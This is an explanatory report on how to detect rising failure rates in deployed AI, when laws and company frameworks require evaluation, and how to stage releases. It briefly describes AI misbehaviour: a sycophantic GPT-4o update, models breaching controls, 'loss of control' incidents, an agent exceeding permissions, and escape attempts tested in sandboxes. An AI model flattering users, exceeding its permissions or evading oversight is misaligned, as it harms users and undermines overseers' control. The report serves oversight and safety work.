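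The number of observations needed to estimate a rare failure rate depends heavily on the formula used. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, allows for the most variable data possible. It requires about 740 million observations to estimate a rate of 10 per 100,000 to within 5 per 100,000. Formulas that adapt to the data's actual variability could require only about 150,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend adaptive formulas, which detected shifts sooner in their experiments.

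The method averages over the whole period since release, so a late rise takes a long time to show. If a chatbot fails at its normal rate for 10 million conversations and the rate then doubles, the average will take another 10 million conversations to reach 50% above normal. Testers can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every point and raising the alarm when any of the tests signals a rise. This will eventually produce false alarms, but testers can choose the average gap between them.

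*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting method called a weighted conformal martingale. It ranks each new case by how badly the model predicted it, compared with a set of reference cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method bets that the ranks will be uneven, so a large win is evidence of a change. As with Wald's test, raising an alarm only when the original stake has grown to 20 times its size limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 5%.

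The weights adjust for harmless changes in who uses the system. In one illustration, a hospital model that predicts sepsis is used on more young adults, whose risk is easy to predict. An unweighted monitor may raise an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one gives more importance to reference cases that resemble the new patients, and raises an alarm only if the new mix of patients does not explain the change. A second monitor, which tracks only the inputs, helps to find the cause. If only the weighted monitor raises an alarm, the patients are probably similar to earlier ones but the relationship between their symptoms and the disease has changed.

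Earlier versions of the paper left out a condition that the proof needs, namely that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. They say their practical results are unaffected.

Both methods need to know the right answer for each case they use. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human judgements by adding many from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the failure rate is

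$$\hat{R} = \text{AI rate on the large sample} + (\text{human rate} - \text{AI rate on the small sample})$$

For example, an AI grader might mark 3% of 100,000 conversations as failures. In a random sample of 1,000 that people also read, the grader marks 3.2% as failures and the people mark 4.5%. Adding the difference of 1.3 percentage points to the original 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4.3%. This correction removes the grader's average error, so the guarantee against false alarms holds even with a bad grader. A better grader makes the estimate more precise, so the alarm can detect a rise in failures sooner.

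| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Delay in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Independent cases with known right answers, and errors with a maximum size | A limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm | 475 to 813 cases, in tests by Prinster and colleagues |
| Prinster and colleagues | Known right answers, accurate weights, and no dependence on the order of past cases | The same | 115 to 192 cases |
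| Zhang and colleagues | A few human judgements from a random sample at every step, and errors with a maximum size | The same | 220 steps, compared with 250 using human judgements alone |

The first two delays come from the same three datasets, on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. The difference between the two methods nearly disappeared when Prinster and colleagues instead allowed about one false alarm every 20,000 cases. The older method then took 111 to 193 cases to raise an alarm and theirs took 102 to 157, with no real difference on the bicycle data.

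Zhang and colleagues measured the third delay in a small language model answering questions from standard benchmarks. At each step, they had one answer with a known mark and 15 marked by another model. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, more than 3,500 answers after the error passed the limit. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alarm came at about step 450. Their default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have been slower.

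None of these delays applies to rare failures. Every prediction about bicycle rentals has a measurable error, so a hundred predictions can contain a lot of evidence. But a hundred chatbot conversations have only a 2% chance of including a failure, even after the failure rate has doubled to 20 per 100,000. Human corrections are also less useful when failures are rare. If people read 1,000 random conversations and the failure rate is 10 per 100,000, there is a 90% chance that they will find no failures and so learn almost nothing about how many the AI grader misses.

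### When the outcome comes late or never

A grader can recognise hateful language as soon as a model produces it, but it may take weeks to learn whether medical advice harmed a patient or code contained a security flaw. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the interval between a decision and knowledge of its outcome the blind period. In card fraud, this period lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. In medicine, it can last years.

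The blind period adds to the statistical delay. In the worked example, the alarm comes after eight days if reviewers can judge each conversation immediately. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, it comes after 38 days, and the number of extra failures rises from about 780 to 3,800.

Developers can watch for indirect signs in the meantime, such as changes in what users ask or in how confident the model is. Solozobov tested such signs on about 590,000 financial transactions, with artificial changes and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of signs detected every change that affected the inputs, but it detected nothing when the pattern of fraud changed and the transactions looked the same. This is a single preprint by an independent researcher, but the negative result follows from logic as much as from the data, because a tool that monitors only inputs can't detect a change that leaves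 them the same.

Fraudsters avoid detection by making their transactions look normal, and people who misuse chatbots can do the same with their requests. Estimating a model's accuracy from its confidence scores can also fail. If the model becomes less accurate without becoming less confident, the estimate will be too high, and the developer may miss the decline.

Most people who get bad advice from a chatbot don't report it, and those who do are not a random sample. If press coverage of a failure doubles the share of affected users who complain, complaints will double even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. The developer can distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in reporting by reviewing a random sample of conversations, which doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

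### What robotaxis show after 271 million miles

Self-driving cars have a longer and clearer public record. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

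Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had almost reached that distance by the end of June 2026. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But the figure of 275 million assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo's cars also drove all their miles on city streets, whereas the American average includes motorways and country roads.

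The results for less severe crashes are much clearer. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer). These figures imply that its cars were in about 185 injury crashes and about three serious ones.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the institute compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates of crashes serious enough to report to the police as 1.28 per million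 miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Showing that the cars have been safer than people so far is different from noticing that they have become more dangerous. Wald's test gives an idea of how long the second would take. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, and with the same alarm threshold of 20, the average delays would be:

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate per million miles | Miles needed to detect a doubling | Time |
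|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable to the police | 1.28 | 6 million | 11 days |
| With injuries | 0.68 | 11 million | 3 weeks |
| With serious injuries or deaths | 0.011 | 700 million | 3.5 years |

Waymo could therefore detect a faulty software update within two weeks if it doubled minor crashes. If the update doubled only the most serious crashes, the increase might not show in the statistics for years, and Waymo would have to discover the problem by investigating individual crashes. Minor crashes are a useful early sign of serious ones only if the same faults cause both.

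Even this record depends on which crashes are counted. American rules require Waymo to report any physical contact with a person, vehicle or object, and its cars had 797 such crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Human drivers often don't report minor bumps. IIHS researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo adjusts for this gap in reporting by raising its estimate of human injury crashes by 32%.

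Averages can also hide local problems. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety figures can understate unusual failures and smaller incidents. A new fault that affects one city or one kind of junction might hardly change the overall crash rate.

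David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, said the current data collection system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because it voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies don't have to publish theirs, so outsiders know about their crashes but not how far their cars drove.

### Recalls of medical AI

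Medical devices that use AI also have a public record of failures in the form of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025, JAMA Health Forum) covers the 950 such devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation.

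Problems that led to a recall in the first year were probably present, or at least discoverable, when the device went on sale. But the 43% figure probably overstates how early recalls tend to come. The FDA authorised many of these devices recently, and a device authorised in January 2024 could have appeared in the study only as an early recall or as no recall. The date of a recall also shows when someone acted, which may be long after the first patient received a wrong result. Some of the 890 devices without a recall may also have errors that nobody has noticed.

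### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

A car has one main job, and a crash usually leaves visible damage. Miles driven are a reasonable measure of exposure, and human drivers provide a baseline. A medical device has an authorised purpose, so investigators can check whether it does what its maker claimed.

General-purpose models have none of these advantages. People use them for tasks as different as homework and hacking, so the risk varies widely between conversations. There is no agreed list of failures and no human failure rate for most of what the models do. The harm often happens elsewhere, after the conversation has ended. Attackers also share inputs that make a model fail, so the failure rate can rise suddenly without any change to the model.

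In other respects, chatbots are easier to monitor. A large service can have more conversations in two months than Waymo has driven miles in its history, and its developer can search old records for a failure that nobody was looking for at the time. The limit on detection is the developer's capacity to recognise failures in so many conversations. Outsiders are less able to monitor chatbots than robotaxis, because they usually know neither the number of failures nor the amount of use.

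Developers also replace models quickly. GPT-5.1 succeeded GPT-5 in ChatGPT after about three months, and GPT-5.2 followed a month later. If a developer reviewed 1% of a million daily conversations, it would take 11 weeks on average to detect a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 100,000. GPT-5.1 would have been replaced before then, and the developer would have had to start counting failures again for GPT-5.2.

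## When do company policies and laws require evaluation?

Most leading developers have published a policy that sets out when they will test their models for severe risks. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies published by December 2025. All but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA address the timing or frequency of evaluations. The policies were voluntary at first, but laws in the European Union and California now build on them.

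### What can trigger an evaluation

A test before a new stage, whether internal use or release, can reveal a danger while the developer can still hold the model back, but it can't show what happens later in that stage, which may last for months.

Company policies and laws can require evaluation when a model's training compute or abilities increase. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts and plan tests around it, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do because it leaves out the effect of better tools and longer reasoning. An increase in abilities is a more direct sign of danger, but developers have to test the model to notice it.

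*A fixed interval.* Regular tests can reveal gradual changes that nobody thought important enough to investigate. The drawback is the wait between them. If an ability doubles every $d$ months and tests are $T$ months apart, it grows between tests by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}$$

With a doubling time of four months, growth between tests is a factor of about 1.7 if tests are three months apart and 2.8 if they are six months apart. A short-lived model such as GPT-5.1 may also be released and retired between two tests.

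Shorter intervals have a drawback too, because they can lead to rushed work. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) explains in the history of its safety policy that the delay gave staff time to draw out more of the model's capabilities, and that the company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing. Even with the extra days, some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The old policy also mentioned a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, but the tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin. Anthropic said it had no technique that could predict such a margin with confidence.

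Developers may have to test a model again after a material change, such as further training or access to new tools. This requirement works well for changes that the developer makes itself, but less well when users invent a better prompting method, because someone at the company has to hear about the method and decide that it matters.

A rule that requires evaluation after an incident can lead to a new test only once something has gone wrong and someone has recognised it. Anthropic took at least 11 weeks to discover the first of its models' breaches, and no such rule could have led to a new test during that time.

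The definition of an incident also matters. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Under its own procedures, OpenAI decides which events count as safety incidents and then which of those it must report.

### OpenAI's three sets of rules

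OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on events rather than dates. It applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless the company has already assessed safeguards for the risks at that level. The examples include:

- every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that OpenAI plans to release
- any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only employees will use it
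- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights
- a minor update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company also picks a checkpoint to test during development.

The last item on the list is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to measure an update's abilities before it can know that they are unexpectedly high. In the framework, OpenAI also assumes that a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model below the "High" threshold normally needs no extra safety measures. It would reconsider if it had reason to believe the new version was much more capable.

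OpenAI's framework requires quick automated tests of every covered model, with warning scores set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and can ask for a slower "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or work by outside experts, but this step is optional. OpenAI treats the abilities it brings out of a model in any single attempt as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. This is a good reason to repeat the tests, but the framework sets no date for doing so.

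The strictest rules on internal use depend on evaluation results. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model with High cyber capabilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI began rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed these thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

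OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, mainly to satisfy the law. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

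This second framework does include an interval. Once every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules

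At the six-month check, a company decides whether to update its report, and it may not run any new tests. The exception for planned releases can also leave a report out of date if the release is cancelled. For example, a company might skip an update because a new model is three weeks away, then shelve that model while the public keeps using the old one.

Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model or suspects a model's risks have changed. For harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than evaluation beforehand. So the earliest evidence about that risk may come from real use.

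OpenAI's framework applies to models the company has released. It also applies to internal use "in some cases", namely when the risk is that a model will get around the company's oversight. It does not clearly cover an employee's misuse of an unreleased model.

In November 2026, OpenAI described its broadest rule on internal use, a safety review between stages. It tests both the model and its safeguards at each stage. During training and again before deployment, it measures how reliably monitors can spot bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. It also has its strongest models continually try to escape from the isolated systems it uses for training.

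These reviews apply when a model moves into internal use, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. But the company announced them in a blog post, which it can change more easily than a framework it publishes to comply with the law. In September it had also said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives early guidelines for this documentation, but the company was still writing the full framework.

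### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. The new policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Each report describes the threats, evaluation results and safeguards, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. Version 3.3 also changed the rules for updates on individual models between reports.

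A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic has released to the public, but it covers an internal model only when Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. This leaves a lot to the company's judgement, even though Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through outside use. The report also describes a review before internal deployment. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, the risks could change considerably within three months.

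Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that separate documents cover legal duties that go beyond the policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objects that the company's legal compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. He also criticises the policy's 2026 rewrite for dropping Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It may test as often as before, but outsiders now have a harder time telling what a bad result would lead to.

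Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, misalignment and the automation of AI research. As METR quotes it, these are levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The first version, in 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.0, from September 2025, calls for an assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities. The company sets its warning scores below the critical level, so that a warning should come before the model reaches it.

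Under Version 3.0, Google DeepMind also reviews the argument for a model's safety before large-scale internal deployment if the model has reached an advanced level of ability in AI research. Smaller internal uses, and models that are dangerous in other ways, don't trigger that review.

### What the laws add

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the requirement began.

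The Act contains little detail about timing. Most of that detail is in its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They also run lighter tests during and after development, at points they can define by time, compute, stage of development or access. They have to define measurable levels for each risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached, which gives them a next threshold to test for. They update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions like those OpenAI lists.

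The Act's duties depend on a model reaching the market. Under the Code, companies should start assessing risks during development, but these rules may never apply to a model that a company keeps entirely for its own research.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The act does not prescribe which tests to run or when, so each developer's framework determines how strict its duty to test is.

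Developers have a reason to promise little, because they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a commitment to test "as appropriate" than a commitment to test every six months.

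California's reporting duties are more specific, and they cover internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Large developers must also publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

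New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it mainly covers published frameworks and reporting, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories to the EU's Code have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. These periods generally start when the developer learns of the incident.

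### Who checks the results?

Requiring a company to test its models produces new evidence, while requiring it to report may only disclose evidence it already has. An audit can do either. Outsiders who review a company's report usually start from evidence the company collected, but those with access to the models can collect their own.

The EU's Code generally expects independent evaluators to test a model as well, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. California law requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

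Much of the outside scrutiny in the United States is therefore voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. METR will carry out two of these, one of alignment and one of monitoring, during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so the assessments should produce evidence before that model is finished.

Anthropic's policy emphasises review of its reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewer. METR has reviewed the company's analysis and, according to thezvi's summary, doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low. Such a review can expose weak reasoning, but it may not reveal a failure that Anthropic's own tests missed.

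The table brings together the main duties at each stage. Company rules are voluntary unless a law makes them binding.

| Stage | Testing or safety review | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI tests a checkpoint if it forecasts severe risk; signatories to the EU's Code run lighter tests at points they choose | In the EU, companies notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold |
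| Start of internal deployment | OpenAI and Anthropic review models first; Google DeepMind does so before large-scale use of models with advanced AI research abilities | No separate report in the EU or California |
| Continuing internal use | OpenAI monitors all use with tools | California: summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; Anthropic: Risk Reports on models that add significant risk |
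| General release | OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess new frontier models; EU law requires evaluation | EU's Code: a model report; California: a public report by release |
| After release, at intervals | No fixed interval for tests at OpenAI or Google DeepMind | EU's Code: an update every six months, with exceptions; Anthropic: Risk Reports every three to six months |
| After a material change | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reassess more capable versions; signatories to the EU's Code reassess if their earlier conclusions no longer hold | EU's Code: an updated report; California: a new report on a substantially modified model |
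| After an incident | Signatories to the EU's Code reassess if the incident undermines their earlier conclusions | EU's Code: 2 to 15 days; California: 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; New York: 72 hours, from 2027 |

The fixed intervals in the table apply to reports, so a company can meet every deadline while relying on test results from before the release.

### How much evidence is enough?

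Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than that in practice. The review found that companies often use phrases like "may consider" for important actions, which makes their decisions hard to predict. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but some of the new wording would probably attract the same criticism.

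Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody had identified yet. Testing triggers based on a list of known dangers would not help with a case like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which passed every required test because none measured sycophancy.

The other finding is that every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is prepared to accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state this as a probability and a severity of harm, then link it to measurable warning signs and to the safeguards each sign would require. Many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

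None of the company frameworks or laws in the table specifies how many trials a test needs or what failure rate the results must rule out. OpenAI bases its decisions on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It says it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it couldn't rule out that it was. This policy is cautious, but outsiders can't tell what evidence would have been enough to rule out the danger.

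Suppose one developer runs 300 realistic conversations before a release and another runs 300,000, and neither sees a serious failure. The second developer's upper bound on the failure rate is a thousand times lower, but both have tested at the required stage and can report no serious failures. If the rules instead set a limit of one serious failure in a million conversations, each developer would need about three million trials without a serious failure, or other evidence that is equally strong.

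## How should testing and the widening of access be timed?

A developer can't rule out rare failures before release, but it can control how many people are exposed to them. If it widens access in steps and sizes each step according to the evidence so far, a fault that the tests missed will do limited damage before someone finds it.

### How large can the next step be?

Suppose a model has completed $n$ interactions without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate may still be as high as $3/n$. If the next stage has $k$ times as many interactions, the expected number of failures in that stage is at most about

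$$kn \times \frac{3}{n} = 3k$$

The $n$ cancels, so the worst case depends only on how large the new stage is compared with the record so far. A developer that goes from 1,000 clean conversations to 10,000 new ones risks as many failures as one that goes from a million to 10 million.

The limit of $3k$ holds with 95% confidence and is deliberately pessimistic. The table also gives the results with a uniform prior.

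| Next stage after 10,000 clean conversations | $k$ | Expected failures, at worst | Expected failures, uniform prior | Chance of no failures, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10,000 conversations | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 100,000 conversations | 10 | 30 | 10 | 9% |

The right value of $k$ depends on how bad one failure would be. A developer might accept 30 rude answers but not three deleted customer databases. If $H$ is the most harm it will accept in a stage and $s$ is the harm from one failure, then

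$$k \leq \frac{H}{3s}$$

Suppose each failure would kill one person and the developer will accept at most 0.01 expected deaths per stage. Then $k$ can be at most 1/300, so 300,000 conversations without a failure would justify only 1,000 more. Doubling the total would take over 200 such stages. For harms this severe, a developer needs other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

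The rule assumes that new users resemble the old ones, but often they don't, because the first users tend to be employees or selected partners. In an expert survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several respondents thought that releasing a model in stages would help reveal unforeseen risks. Others objected that some risks emerge only when more people, or more varied people, use the model, and that bad actors could wait for the full release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board could choose who gets early access, to broaden the range of uses. Auditors would then also have less reason to fear losing access for sharing unflattering results.

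Failures also have to be independent, which they are not if someone posts a prompt online that reliably defeats the safeguards.

The third assumption is that the developer notices every failure. If its graders miss half of them at random, the limit doubles to $6k$.

Retraining the model largely resets the count. If the developer sees one failure and continues without changing the model, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the next step has to be about a third smaller to keep the risk the same.

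### What a slow alarm costs

The limit of $3k$ applies if nobody intervenes during the stage. A developer that monitors the model can stop sooner, and the harm then depends on how quickly it reacts:

$$\text{failures before a stop} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{traffic} \times \text{delay}$$

A model that fails in 2 of every 100,000 interactions and handles a million interactions a day will fail about 20 times a day. If the developer withdraws it within an hour, there will be about 0.8 failures on average. After three days there will be 60, and after 60 days 1,200. OpenAI took about three days to notice that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic and about two more to withdraw it. At the rate in this example, those two extra days would have added 40 failures, so the total depends on how long withdrawal takes as well as how soon the developer notices the problem.

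The delay also limits how fast access can grow. A stage counts as clean only once the developer has had time to notice any failures in it, so each step lasts at least as long as the detection delay. With $k = 0.1$, the record grows by 10% per step and takes just over seven steps to double. That is about seven hours if the delay is one hour, three weeks if it is three days, and more than 14 months if it is 60 days. By shortening the delay, better monitoring lets a developer widen access faster at the same risk, which gives the developer a commercial reason to pay for it.

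### A worked schedule

The schedule below is for an imaginary coding agent, and all the numbers are invented. A serious failure means that the agent damages or breaks into something it had no permission to touch. The developer will accept up to three expected serious failures per stage inside the company, where it has backups and can repair most damage, so $k$ is 1. Once outsiders are using the agent, the developer will accept only 0.3 per stage, so $k$ is 0.1. The developer needs a day to notice a serious failure and stop the agent.

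| Stage | Question it can answer | Test | Evidence needed to proceed | Retest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint that follows instructions | Can the agent already attack well-protected systems? | Hacking tasks without trained refusals, on computers with no internet connection | Scores below a warning level, with a margin for later gains; otherwise, stronger security first | A doubling of training compute, or a sudden jump in scores |
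| Near-final checkpoint | Does it exceed its permissions when a task is hard, and would monitors notice? | 3,000 simulated tasks, a tenth of them lasting a full day; 100 planted violations | No serious failures; monitors catch at least 95 of the violations | Further training, new tools or longer tasks |
| Small internal use | Does real work bring out failures that the simulation missed? | 3,000 monitored tasks for 100 employees | No serious failures; an explanation for every alert | A serious failure, or a new kind of minor one |
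| Wide internal use | How often does it fail in employees' work? | More monitored tasks, doubling the total four times | No serious failures in 48,000 real tasks | A serious failure, or a new technique that makes the agent more capable |
| Limited release | Does it fail for outside users or under attack? | Attacks by hired experts, then 4,800 tasks for customers, growing by 10% a day | No reliable attack; no serious failures in 100,000 outside tasks | A successful attack, or a use unlike those tested |
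| General release | Is the failure rate rising? | Monitoring of every task and human review of a random sample | No serious failures; access keeps growing by 10% a day | An alarm, a material update, or six months without a full test |

If the simulation is realistic, the 3,000 simulated tasks put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of serious failures, so up to three could be expected in the first 3,000 real tasks. By the end of wide internal use, the bound is 1 in 16,000, and the developer lets customers run a tenth as many tasks as its employees have completed.

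It then starts a new count, because customers may use the agent differently from employees. If the number of clean outside tasks grows by 10% a day, it rises from 4,800 to 100,000 in about 32 days and to a million in another 24, when the agent is handling about 100,000 tasks a day. If problems took a week to detect instead of a day, the same 56 increases of 10% would take more than a year. If they took an hour to detect, the increases would take less than three days, which would leave little time for slow harms to appear.

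Hired experts attack the agent before customers receive it because the step rule gives no protection against deliberate misuse.

Suppose a serious failure occurs on the fortieth day after customers first get access. The developer pauses the release, builds new tests from the incident and retrains the agent, then returns to the near-final checkpoint. This is expensive, so the developer will be tempted to call the failure minor and continue. It can resist more easily if it has written down beforehand what counts as serious and who decides.

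OpenAI uses a similar sequence of stages, with different protections at each. During training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains broader access, OpenAI relies increasingly on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The imaginary developer does much the same, but also decides in advance how many clean tasks it needs before widening access.

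### Staged release since GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example of staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that OpenAI released four sizes of the model over nine months while studying possible harms with outside partners.

Before OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, it knew of five other groups that had replicated it, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, also replicated it in August. A staged release gives a developer time only until someone else releases an equivalent model.

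GPT-2's stages also provided weaker evidence than those in the worked schedule, because each stage introduced a larger model. An absence of problems with the smallest version is little evidence about the largest, which might have abilities that the others lack. A developer can instead release the same model to more users at each stage. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected organisations and keeping the model on the developer's own service, where it can easily be updated or withdrawn.

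Restricted access can also give other people time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a public release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company instead offered it to selected technology partners, so that defenders could get ahead before less careful developers had equally capable models. The partners could use that time to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, even if they never observed a failure in the model.

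### A minimum wait before internal use

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) suggested that regulation or industry standards could set a minimum length for evaluations before deployment, including the time outside researchers have access. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposed a similar rule for internal use. This rule addresses METR's concern that a model can be dangerous before its release.

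Under this proposal, a developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents, take longer to find.

The rule would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Less capable models would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

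Training could continue during the wait. Annawang considered blocking it, but thought that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. If training continues, however, the tested checkpoint may be obsolete by the time staff can use it, and a newer version needs its own wait before they can use it instead.

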